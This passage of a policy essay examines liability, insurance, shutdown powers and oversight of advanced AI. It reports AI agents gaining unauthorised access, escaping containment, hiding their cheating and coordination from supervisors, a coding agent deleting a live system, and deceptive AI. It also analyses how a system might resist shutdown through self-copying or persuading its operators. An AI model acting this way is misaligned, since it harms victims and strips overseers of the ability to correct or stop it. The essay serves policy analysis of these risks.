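A developer that expects such awards has a reason to reduce the risk of the catastrophe, and a firm with $50 billion can pay a $2 billion award.

American law would have to change first. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil expects to be hard to prove in most cases of AI harm. They also dislike punitive awards that greatly exceed compensation, and this one would be 200 times as large. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would satisfy the Constitution. At nine times compensation, the participants would get $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5% of what Weil's formula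 requires. A legislature could remove the malice requirement, but it couldn't override the constitutional limit.

The jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. If one expert put it at 0.001% and another at 2%, punitive damages could range from $10 million to $20 billion. Weil calls this a formidable challenge but points out that regulators face it too, since they can't decide how strict to be without some idea of the risk. A jury at least knows how the system failed. The comparison is fair, but a jury has to name a sum, while a regulator can often act on a rough judgement that a risk is too high.

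Another difficulty is that Weil's award equals the expected catastrophic harm from one deployment, H, so it fully corrects the developer's incentive only if every deployment of this kind ends in a lawsuit. If only a fraction q of them do, the award has to be H/q. A firm with assets A can pay this only if q is at least H/A, and below that it is judgment-proof again. For a $50 billion firm, q has to be at least 4% in the clinical trial case and at least 20% in the case with $10 billion of expected harm.

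### Whether small cases give warning of large ones

Weil accepts that the proposal works badly if warning cases are unlikely. Events in 2026 suggest that some kinds of warning case do occur. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that in one incident a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer.

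These incidents would be poor grounds for lawsuits because they did so little damage. A plaintiff with a few thousand dollars of losses may never find a lawyer, and a company can settle quietly with one who does. Weil's method depends on harms that are large enough to bring to court but small enough to pay for. Lawmakers could widen that range by letting a public official sue over a near miss that injured nobody.

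Small cases may not resemble large ones. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the four models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. The incidents are therefore good warnings of a disaster in which an agent does great damage while carrying out its instructions. They are much less useful as warnings of an agent that behaves well until it can achieve its aims, because such an agent would avoid causing a small scandal first. The AI in Weil's clinical trial was caught partly because injured patients would reveal what it was hiding. Warning cases of deception will therefore come mostly from systems that are bad at it, and they may become rarer as capability rises.

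Developers could also prevent the warnings without reducing the danger. For example, an AI company might screen every message its agents send to patients, which would prevent another recruitment scandal but leave the agents' tendency to deceive unchanged. In a comment on the proposal, Weil agrees that liability could push firms to do this. He would award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If the cheapest measure is retraining the model, and this would make both 10% less likely, the firm pays in full. If the cheapest measure would make the small harm 10% less likely but the catastrophe only 1% less likely, the firm pays much less. This is sound in principle, but the jury would have to estimate another number, and to do that well they would need to understand why the model deceived people.

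Weil's proposal looks strongest for accidents and misuse involving systems whose failures are easy to see. If a system is capable, patient and deceptive, there may be no small case for courts to punish.

### What an insurer has to know

Insurance could in principle make a firm bear the full expected cost of its risk in advance, even if its own assets couldn't cover the damage. If the law required the company with $50 billion to insure itself fully, it would pay a premium of about $10 billion. Weil proposes a requirement of this kind, with the amount of cover rising with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a model unless it could buy insurance at an affordable price or raise enough capital to cover itself.

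To set a premium, an insurer needs data on how often losses occur and how large they are, and it needs the losses to be mostly independent. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost never see more than 130, so a premium of $13,000 per firm is enough. If all 10,000 firms use the same AI model and a single flaw affects them all, the insurer still collects $130 million a year, but it has no claims in most years and then $10 billion of claims at once.

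AI is difficult to insure because its risks are hard to predict and its losses can be linked. EconoFact reports that insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives an example of linked losses in which a badly calibrated camera system approves an entire defective production run. A human inspector might have let through one bad unit, but the AI's mistake leads to thousands of identical claims. More years of data will help insurers predict ordinary errors like this one, but will help less with frontier models, which developers replace every few months with more capable ones.

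The insurer also has to be able to see what precautions its customer takes. Shavell showed that compulsory insurance improves safety if insurers can observe precautions and worsens it if they can't. In the example above, an insurer that could verify the $2 billion safety measure would cut the premium by $5 billion, so the company would adopt the measure. An insurer that couldn't verify precautions would charge the same either way, so the company would have no financial reason to adopt even the $0.2 billion measure, which it would have bought without insurance. Compulsory insurance therefore still requires somebody to understand the system well enough to judge its safeguards, but it moves this job from a regulator to an insurer.

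### Exclusions for AI

Until recently, insurers covered many AI losses without having decided to. Ordinary business policies did not mention AI, so a customer could claim for an injury that AI had helped to cause. Lawyers call this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" cover that insurers discovered in their policies about twenty years ago, when customers began claiming for hacking losses.

Insurers were already cautious about the large developers in 2025. In October, Insurance Journal (2025) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Another person told the newspaper the figure was much lower, but the sources agreed it fell far short of the claims the company might face. OpenAI had raised roughly $60 billion from investors and was considering using some of it for self-insurance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic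 could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI lawsuits*. A firm that self-insures sets aside its own money for claims, so it still can't pay more than it has.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to commercial general liability insurance, the basic policy that covers a business if it injures someone or damages property. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes them:

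| Form | What it removes from the policy, if generative AI is involved |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

The form excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI, which Lyons says it defines as a trained system able to create content or responses, including text and code. This wording is broad enough that an insurer might refuse a claim if a factory manager asked a chatbot to summarise an accident report and a worker later got hurt because the summary left something out. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create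 Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed by April to use these forms or their own versions. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in 49 states by mid-year, but these records don't show how many customers have lost cover. In July an executive at Verisk, which owns the Insurance Services Office, told Jergler that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting the forms. Some may prefer to cover AI for an extra premium. However, Rosanes (2026) reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that in August there was still no state-approved product to replace the lost cover.

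An exclusion removes the insurer's money but doesn't reduce what a business owes its victims, so smaller businesses become judgment-proof (unable to pay what a court awards) for harms they could previously have paid for. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Gregory Allen (2026) thinks insurers' retreat will also hold back useful AI, and he wants the government to help build a market for AI insurance. Better data and new insurance products could fix much of this, as they did for hacking.

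*Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October prospectus warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity or expertise of one insurer or even the entire industry. That is, insurers might lack the money to cover the losses or the knowledge to price the risk. The filing also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance didn't fully pay for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is less than a six-hundredth of the harm in the trillion-dollar example.

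Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, comment on a draft report for California's governor. They argue that insurance without liability probably won't make companies bear the costs of their risks, since a company that owes its victims nothing has little reason to buy cover. However, Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could greatly increase what people pay to insure against injury, and could leave them worse off if the gain in safety is worth less than the added cost.

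### The nuclear model

Governments have stepped in before when private insurers couldn't cover the worst case. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what American nuclear operators could owe after an accident and required them to buy insurance up to the cap, so the public in effect bears the cost of anything larger.

A similar law for AI would make victims more likely to be paid, but it would weaken deterrence. If Congress capped the liability of the company in the example at $10 billion, its expected payment would fall from $0.5 billion to $0.1 billion. Weil rejects this approach for that reason. Weak deterrence matters less for nuclear power because regulators know how to make a power station safe and can order operators to do it, whereas nobody can write equivalent rules for a highly capable AI system.

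The government could instead charge a premium for the risk it takes on. In the example, a fair premium for losses above $10 billion would be 1% of $990 billion, or $9.9 billion, which would restore nearly all of the missing incentive. But officials would need the same understanding that private insurers lack, both to know that the risk was 1% and not 0.1% or 5%, and to lower the premium for developers that became safer.

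Reactor owners must also contribute to a shared pool after a major accident at any owner's plant. This gives them a reason to monitor each other, and a similar pool could give the few companies that build frontier models the same reason. These companies understand the technology better than any insurer. But they are fierce competitors, and their combined assets could be too small to cover the worst disasters.

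### Tracing harm to a responsible party

A victim who finds a solvent defendant still has to prove that the defendant caused the harm. In a negligence case, the victim also has to show that a reasonable firm could have foreseen that kind of harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that AI strains the assumptions behind these requirements, such as traceable causation and identifiable human decisions, and so systematically disadvantages claimants.

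Anthropic's vending-machine experiment shows how responsibility for an AI agent's actions can be split among several parties. When the Wall Street Journal ran an improved version in its office, the agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish, as Gardhouse and colleagues recount. Anthropic had built the model, the newspaper had deployed it, and users could easily manipulate it. A court could probably decide who was liable for the console. It would have more difficulty if agents from five companies had negotiated with each other and caused a power cut that none would have caused alone.

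Foreseeability may be a smaller obstacle to liability than it seems. A developer often can't predict exactly what an agent will do, but courts generally ask only whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. After the break-ins of 2026, any frontier developer would struggle to claim that it hadn't expected an agent to hack into someone's computer. A prospectus with more than 90 pages of risk factors would also be useful evidence for a plaintiff.

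The best-known cases concern chatbots and teenagers. A family has sued OpenAI over the suicide of a teenager who had been using ChatGPT, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). Earlier, a Florida mother sued Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead, including those that the app was a defective product. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided how much the chatbot had contributed to his death. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, Weil discusses the Character.AI case and how to divide responsibility among the developer of a model, the maker of an application and the user.

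Lawmakers have begun to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue over defective designs.

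The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software and AI as products. Victims don't have to prove negligence. A court can also presume a defect, or its connection to the injury, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. This largely removes the victim's disadvantage in not understanding the system. But a manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The less anyone understands a model, the more useful this defence could become, although member states may limit it. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made negligence easier to prove, but in February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

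Legislation can't fix every tracing problem. An agent that breaks into a bank could also delete the logs that identify it, and someone an AI has skilfully misled may never learn that they have grounds to sue. Both problems grow with capability. Use of a model with published weights is hard to trace even when the model conceals nothing, because someone who runs it at home leaves no customer record. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists built a bioweapon with a modified copy of its model Llama 4. But no court would make Meta pay if Chinese developers learned from Llama 4, their progress put pressure on OpenAI to move faster, and OpenAI then released something dangerous.

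Courts also have limited reach. A victim may win a lawsuit against a foreign developer and never collect damages, and private lawsuits become less workable if a government takes over its AI companies. Weil would like a treaty requiring the United States and China to enforce each other's judgments but doubts that it is feasible.

### Judging after the event

Weil's best argument for liability is that it doesn't need a regulator who understands the system in advance. A licensing authority has to predict how a model might fail, while a court examines a failure that has already happened, with experts from both sides to explain it. Under strict liability, the court hardly has to understand the model at all. For example, a jury can find that a drug pump delivered a fatal dose without knowing why the software chose that dose. The developer, which knows the system best, decides how much to spend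 on safety.

For ordinary harms, this advantage is large and can remain even when the capability gap is wide. If the software were far more capable than everyone in the courtroom, the dose would still be in the pump's records and the manufacturer would still have assets to pay damages. Human oversight of the same pump would fail at a much smaller capability gap, because the nurse would have to recognise a wrong dose before the patient received it.

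But the developer still has to understand its system well enough to know which precautions work. Anthropic has told investors that it may deploy models whose behaviour it can't adequately verify. Liability gives such a company a reason to do more research or to wait, but how strong that reason is depends on how much the company expects to pay. For a catastrophe, the $0.5 billion limit applies here too.

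Both ways of raising that limit require someone to judge the risk. Weil's punitive damages require a jury to estimate how likely a disaster was that didn't occur, and compulsory insurance requires an insurer to estimate the chance of disaster before the system goes into use. Liability therefore loses its special advantage where the stakes are highest. A government could reasonably rely on strict liability and compulsory insurance for injuries, fraud and break-ins costing up to a few billion dollars. For an engineered pandemic, it would need an instrument that works before the harm, because afterwards there may not be enough money to cover the damages or enough survivors to collect them.

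## Shutdown orders and the power to enforce them

A shutdown order has to take effect while it can still prevent harm. An official, a court or the company itself decides that a system must stop, and somebody stops it. The enforcer must be stronger than whoever resists, whether that is the firm or the AI system. Other instruments make the same assumption less visibly. A licensing authority that refuses permission expects the firm to obey because the police could otherwise close the data centre.

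Lawyers rarely argue about whether the enforcer is stronger than those it enforces the law against, because modern states nearly always are. Two philosophers asked what would happen to justice and law without a rough balance of power.

### Hume and Hart on equality of power

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines creatures who live among us and can reason, but are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us, however badly we treated them. He thinks common humanity would oblige us to give them "gentle usage", but that we would owe them no justice and they could hold no property against us. Hume sees justice as a set of conventions, such as respect for property, that people keep because they all gain when everybody keeps them. We would gain nothing by keeping these conventions with creatures who could never make us regret breaking them.

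If an AI system became that much stronger than people, people would be in the position of Hume's creatures. The system would have no self-interested reason to obey a court. People would depend on its benevolence, and therefore on how well its developer had trained it. Hume's own example is discouraging, since he writes that the Europeans' superiority over Native Americans tempted them to throw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. However, the argument applies only to a party incapable of any resistance, so it does not apply to people who can still cut off a system's electricity, even if the system outthinks all of them.

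H.L.A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), lists "approximate equality" among the facts about human beings that explain why legal systems have the rules they do. People differ in strength and intelligence, but nobody is strong enough to dominate the others for long without help, since even the strongest have to sleep. Nearly everyone therefore benefits from mutual restraint, and those who keep the rules can combine against the few who don't. States are far less equal, and Hart thinks this helps to explain why international law has no sanctions comparable to those of domestic law.

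Hart treats approximate equality as a fact that could have been otherwise. An AI system doesn't sleep, and thousands of copies of it can work together. If such a system could do without people, the law might constrain it only about as much as international law constrains a great power. But Hart's equality only rules out domination "without cooperation," and dictators have dominated millions with the help of soldiers and officials. A system that could win enough human help might therefore escape control long before it was stronger than everyone else combined. Rost's cognitive comparability concerns whether people can judge a stronger mind, while Hume and Hart bear on whether people could act on a correct judgment.

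### Recalls, shutdown duties and seizure

Lawmakers have drafted several powers to stop an AI system. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down promptly and fully. Governments could also seize a model through nationalisation, an option that S.2938 raises. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes further and would provide for the supervised destruction of any superintelligence. Sanders and Casar also list subverting shutdown commands among the abilities developers would have to remove.

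Each power meets different trouble depending on who or what stands in the way:

| Power | The company refuses | Copies are already public | The system resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Fines usually work | Reaches only the copies whose owners comply | Works only if the hosts can remove it |
| Shutdown duty | Officials can cut the power | Covers only the developer's own machines | Fails if the system can disable the switch |
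| Seizure | Police can occupy the site | Captures one copy among many | Officials take over a system they can't control |
| Supervised destruction | Prison is a strong threat | Nobody can show that the last copy is gone | Takes more force than the system has |

### When the company refuses

A government can nearly always overpower a company on its own territory, if necessary by cutting off the electricity to its data centres and arresting its managers. States also give corporations their legal existence and can dissolve them. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) describes this power to dissolve corporations as an off-switch that already exists.

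Dissolving the company doesn't stop its model from being used, though. The weights would probably be the company's most valuable asset, and creditors would want to sell them, so a ban needs a separate power to destroy the model. An inspector who watches technicians wipe the drives can't tell whether somebody copied the weights earlier, so in practice the agency would have to rely on access logs and on employees who were willing to talk.

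Dependence on the model may be a greater obstacle than defiance. If hospitals, banks and power companies all run on one model, shutting it down would harm the public immediately, while the danger it would avert is uncertain. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governments could reduce the harm by requiring essential services to keep a fallback, which takes money and planning. But the more capable the model, the harder it is to find an adequate fallback, so officials may hesitate to order a shutdown even when nobody resists them.

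### When copies are already public

Car recalls work because manufacturers know roughly who owns the cars and because each repair leaves one fewer dangerous car. The developer of a dangerous AI model usually doesn't know who has copies of it, and copies can be replaced. If a recall reached 99% of 100,000 copies, anyone with one of the remaining 1,000 could make 100,000 more. SB 1047's shutdown duty covered only models under the developer's own control, which was realistic but left out every copy that someone else had downloaded.

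A recall would still have some effect, because most businesses would comply, including the websites that distribute models and the cloud companies that run them. This would hinder anyone who wanted to run thousands of copies, since they would have to rent a lot of hardware, but it would do little to stop a criminal who needs only one copy.

Shutdown orders, like bans on possession, are hard to enforce because models are easy to copy, and each remaining copy is more dangerous when the model is more capable. Once a developer has published the weights, no later order can fully reverse the publication, so a government worried about a model has to act beforehand.

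### When the system itself resists

A system might resist shutdown simply because it can't finish its task once it is switched off. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed some of the abilities this would take. According to Axios, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and took part in the attack to find answers to an assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. Fighting off a shutdown is very different from cheating on an assignment, but it would also require a system to escape, coordinate and conceal its actions.

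Delay would make such a system harder to shut down if it could copy itself. If the number of copies doubled every two days, ten copies would become about 330,000 in a month, and overseers would have to remove more than 29% of the copies every day to reduce their number. Real growth would slow as the system ran out of suitable computers, since a frontier model can't run on an ordinary laptop. Even so, no single operator could stop all the later copies, whereas one with a power switch could have stopped the first ten.

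*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, examines how the United States could respond to such an AI. It assumes that the AI has spread around the world, threatens humanity or the government's survival, and may be able to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer considers only options with global reach that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice.

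One option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, producing an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's 150 million square kilometres of land would take about 150 detonations. Buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless one with metal siding reduces it tenfold, so the data centres that mattered most might survive. The pulse might also disable the power grid, which people would need to fight whatever was left of the AI. Other nuclear states could mistake the operation for a first strike and retaliate.

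Another option is to shut down the internet by disrupting either the systems that direct its traffic or its physical connections. The internet has few central points of failure, with more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 undersea cables in service or planned. The United States is best placed to disrupt the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are headquartered there. But that system exists for human convenience, and Vermeer thinks a capable AI might manage without it. A shutdown would also only contain the AI, and people would still have to coordinate its eradication without the internet.

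The last option is to use other AI against the rogue system. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread widely and use up the computing power the rogue system needs, and "hunter/killer" AI, which would find and delete it. The hunter would have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue system might have to search for hardware. But a hunter independent enough to win might also escape control, and the restrictions needed to prevent that might make it lose. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other options, but highly speculative.

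Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against an AI that has spread worldwide, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. The study is preliminary and leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, so its finding about technical tools applies mainly to an AI that has already spread. A shutdown order given in time has a good chance of stopping an AI that still runs only in its developer's buildings.

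### Noticing a loss of control

Companies hold the best evidence that a system has escaped control, such as internal logs, but may be slow to share it. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied how much outsiders could detect from public sources. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and open-source intelligence, which investigators use to track weapons programmes and human rights abuses.

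Bollinger and colleagues found that detection is partly feasible and identified 12 kinds of trace. For example, users post transcripts in which a model deceives or disobeys them, and one monitoring project has already documented hundreds of real incidents from such reports. An agent may also do far more than its task requires, or pursue a trivial aim with great sophistication. Advanced models need so much hardware to run that most of their traffic passes through a few cloud providers. They consider this traffic the most reliable place to look, but the providers, who can see it best, are not the ones who currently monitor AI for danger.

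Public sources can't reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They also reveal less about models that people run on their own machines, which are the hardest to recall. Nobody has validated the methods for detecting a loss of control from public sources against a confirmed case.

Some losses of control involve no escape. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues expect cases like this, in which an institution willingly gives an agent access, to be the more immediate danger. As agents prove useful, operators gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up.

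Officials also have to know whose system is responsible before they can decide where to send the order. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior American security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attributing the attack emerged as a key need because the international response depended on it. A government that blames a rival state for a runaway system's actions may start a conflict with the country whose help it most needs.

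### The objection that capability is not power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to inferring control from capability. They distinguish what a system can do from its power to change its environment. A brilliant system with no bank account, no network connection and no authority has little power, and people decide how much of each to grant. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore rely on familiar measures, such as monitoring AI systems and giving each one only the access its task needs. If they are right, enforcer superiority is compatible with a wide capability gap as long as people are careful about permissions.

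One reply is that people are not careful about how much access they give agents, because agents are more useful when they have more of it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) recalls an old prediction that society would reject autonomous agents without credible means of making them safe, and observes that it hasn't come true. Better rules could correct this lack of restraint. The other reply is that capable agents can obtain power that nobody granted them. OpenAI's agents had no permission to enter Hugging Face's systems, but they were good enough at hacking to get in.

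The objection still refutes any simple argument that a system smarter than its overseers must be able to overpower them. To defy a shutdown order, the system has to use its ability to get access, money, hardware or human help, and overseers can try to block each of these. Human help is the hardest to block because the people who provide it may believe they are acting freely.

### Losing without a fight

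A system that can persuade its operator to leave it running does not need to disable the switch. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first published in June, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000.

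The debaters shifted people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. Coaching that let the debaters practise against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it. The AI's advantage seems to come from volume, since it replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. People also mostly could not tell the AI's accurate claims from its inaccurate ones.

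In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking with the AI raised it by about 21 pence. But the effects faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, neither the fundraisers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new donation.

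Covert persuasion in everyday use was much less effective. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for ordinary purposes. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. The main obstacle was a lack of opportunity. Even after the researchers changed the platform to encourage talk about economics, 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

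These results are reassuring about mass manipulation but less so about shutdown. An operator deciding whether to stop a system is already discussing the relevant subject with it or reading its reports. The persuasive effect also needs to last only until the time to act has passed.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a narrower prediction, which these experiments don't contradict. They expect that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, and they discount tests in which people give a bonus to charity, since people often do that anyway. But keeping the system running may be in an operator's interest. She could lose her job for shutting down a profitable service on a false alarm, so the system only has to convince her that the alarm is false.

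Overseers can design the shutdown decision to be harder for a system to influence. Suppose a system has an independent 30% chance of talking each of three officers out of a shutdown. If all three must agree to the order, the system succeeds 66% of the time, because it only has to persuade one. If any officer can give the order alone, the system has to persuade all three and succeeds less than 3% of the time. One good argument might sway all three, so the real figure in the second case would be higher. Hackenburg and colleagues' results also suggest limiting how much the system can write to the officers, or keeping it out of the discussion.

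### AI that follows the law

If overseers may one day be unable to force a system to stop, developers could try to build systems that stop when the law requires it. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to obey human laws. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises the proposal, an agent should refuse illegal actions even when they would serve the person it works for. The law already holds human agents to this standard. An employee who dumps toxic waste can't excuse himself by saying that his manager told him to.

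A law-following system would comply with a valid shutdown order whether or not anyone could enforce it. In Hume's terms, its training would restrain it when a balance of power no longer did. The proposal therefore doesn't assume that enforcers are more powerful than the system. It assumes instead that developers can instil a disposition to obey, and that this disposition will hold when the system could disobey without consequences. Overseers would have to confirm this in advance, using tests that a capable system may recognise as tests. A human employee can also go to prison for disobeying, which gives him a reason to obey that a system lacks.

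The laws also have to suit AI systems. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful at superhuman speed or scale, such as when many agents learn to get around the rules against manipulating financial markets. Concepts such as criminal intent are also hard to apply to software. These problems matter less for shutdown, because an order to stop is short and clear, but whose order counts is harder to settle. If two governments claim authority over the same system, or an official gives an order without legal power, the system has to decide who is right, and its overseers have to accept its decision.

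### Rights as a bargain

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, take the opposite approach and ask what would give a system with its own goals a reason to remain peaceful. They consider AI that is at least somewhat misaligned, can think strategically and has moderate power in the real world. Under current law, such a system is property, and its owner will want to switch it off or reprogram it once its goals prove wrong. The system therefore has a strong incentive to resist, which gives people more reason to act first. Threatening it with penalties does little to deter it, since it already expects to be switched off or reprogrammed.

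The result is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to war. The numbers below are invented. People's payoff comes first and the AI's second:

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI holds back, people get 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AI attacks, people get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and each gets 1.

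Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, which companies already have. A system could then, for example, sell a cure for a disease in exchange for computing power to use as it likes. If years of such trade are worth 4 to each side, mutual peace is now worth 7 to each, and neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But in this example a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. A contract not to attack wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a breach.

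The bargain depends on both sides expecting courts to keep enforcing AI contracts, and on people having something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein think people will have something to sell for longer than most expect, because of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because it frees her time for surgery. The same reasoning applies to AI only while AI labour is scarce. An AI has little reason to hire a person if running another copy of itself costs less than feeding that person. People who can neither resist AI nor offer it anything are again in the same position as Hume's creatures, so the bargain is most plausible for moderately powerful systems.

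Salib and Goldstein doubt that giving AI a right not to be shut down would reduce conflict, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI improved, and because whatever the right gave AI, it would take from people. Several prominent figures, including Yoshua Bengio and Mustafa Suleyman, fear that rights for AI would make it harder to shut down.

Alexander and Simon answer that fear for hypothetical future systems that qualify as persons, and don't propose rights for current models. They argue that under American law the state could still require an off-switch that suspends such a system and stores its weights and state, much as it can quarantine a patient or hold a suspect before trial. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify, so the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's provision for destroying systems could be challenged. They also think a system may cooperate if it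 expects to survive and fight if it faces deletion.

The argument for storing a system's weights instead of deleting them depends on the system believing that someone will eventually switch it back on, and a company that has already built a better model may have no reason to do so. A thief could also steal the stored weights, or a later government could restart the system. Overseers would have to weigh these risks against the chance that a threat of deletion provokes resistance.

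### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also stop one another's projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", which they model on nuclear deterrence. As Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr summarise the idea in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), if one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would respond with preventive sabotage. A government that expected this might not make the attempt. States could carry out the threat without a court, and they would not have to overpower a superintelligence, because they would act before one existed.

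Deterrence by sabotage requires rivals to notice the project, judge that it is close to a dangerous level, and be able to damage it badly enough. This is easier while frontier training needs vast sites, and harder if falling compute requirements let a state use smaller, hidden ones or if automated AI researchers make the last stage very quick. A nuclear power can wait until an attack has begun and still retaliate, but a state that waits for its rival to finish a superintelligence may no longer be able to threaten it. The state therefore has to act on uncertain evidence, and may sabotage an ordinary project by mistake. The target also has to accept the damage without starting a war.

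In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that the United States should instead make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy assumes that a well-prepared country could survive whatever AI makes possible, but it doesn't depend on winning the race or slowing it down.

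## Overseers who rely on AI

The "hunter/killer" programs that Vermeer describes would use one AI against another in an emergency. Overseers can also use AI for routine work long before any emergency, such as reading an agent's logs, testing a model before its release or looking for gaps in a licence application. This use of AI is the main reply to the worry that AI will outgrow the people who oversee it. A capability gap depends on the overseer's ability as well as the system's, and overseers who use AI become more capable as AI improves. If they keep up, AI could stay at stage two indefinitely, however far it surpasses any one person.

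Overseers who rely on an AI helper need one that is capable enough to detect problems and trustworthy enough to report them. Its errors have to differ from those of the system it checks, or it will approve the mistakes that matter. People also have to be able to assess the helper, or they will have replaced one system they can't assess with another.

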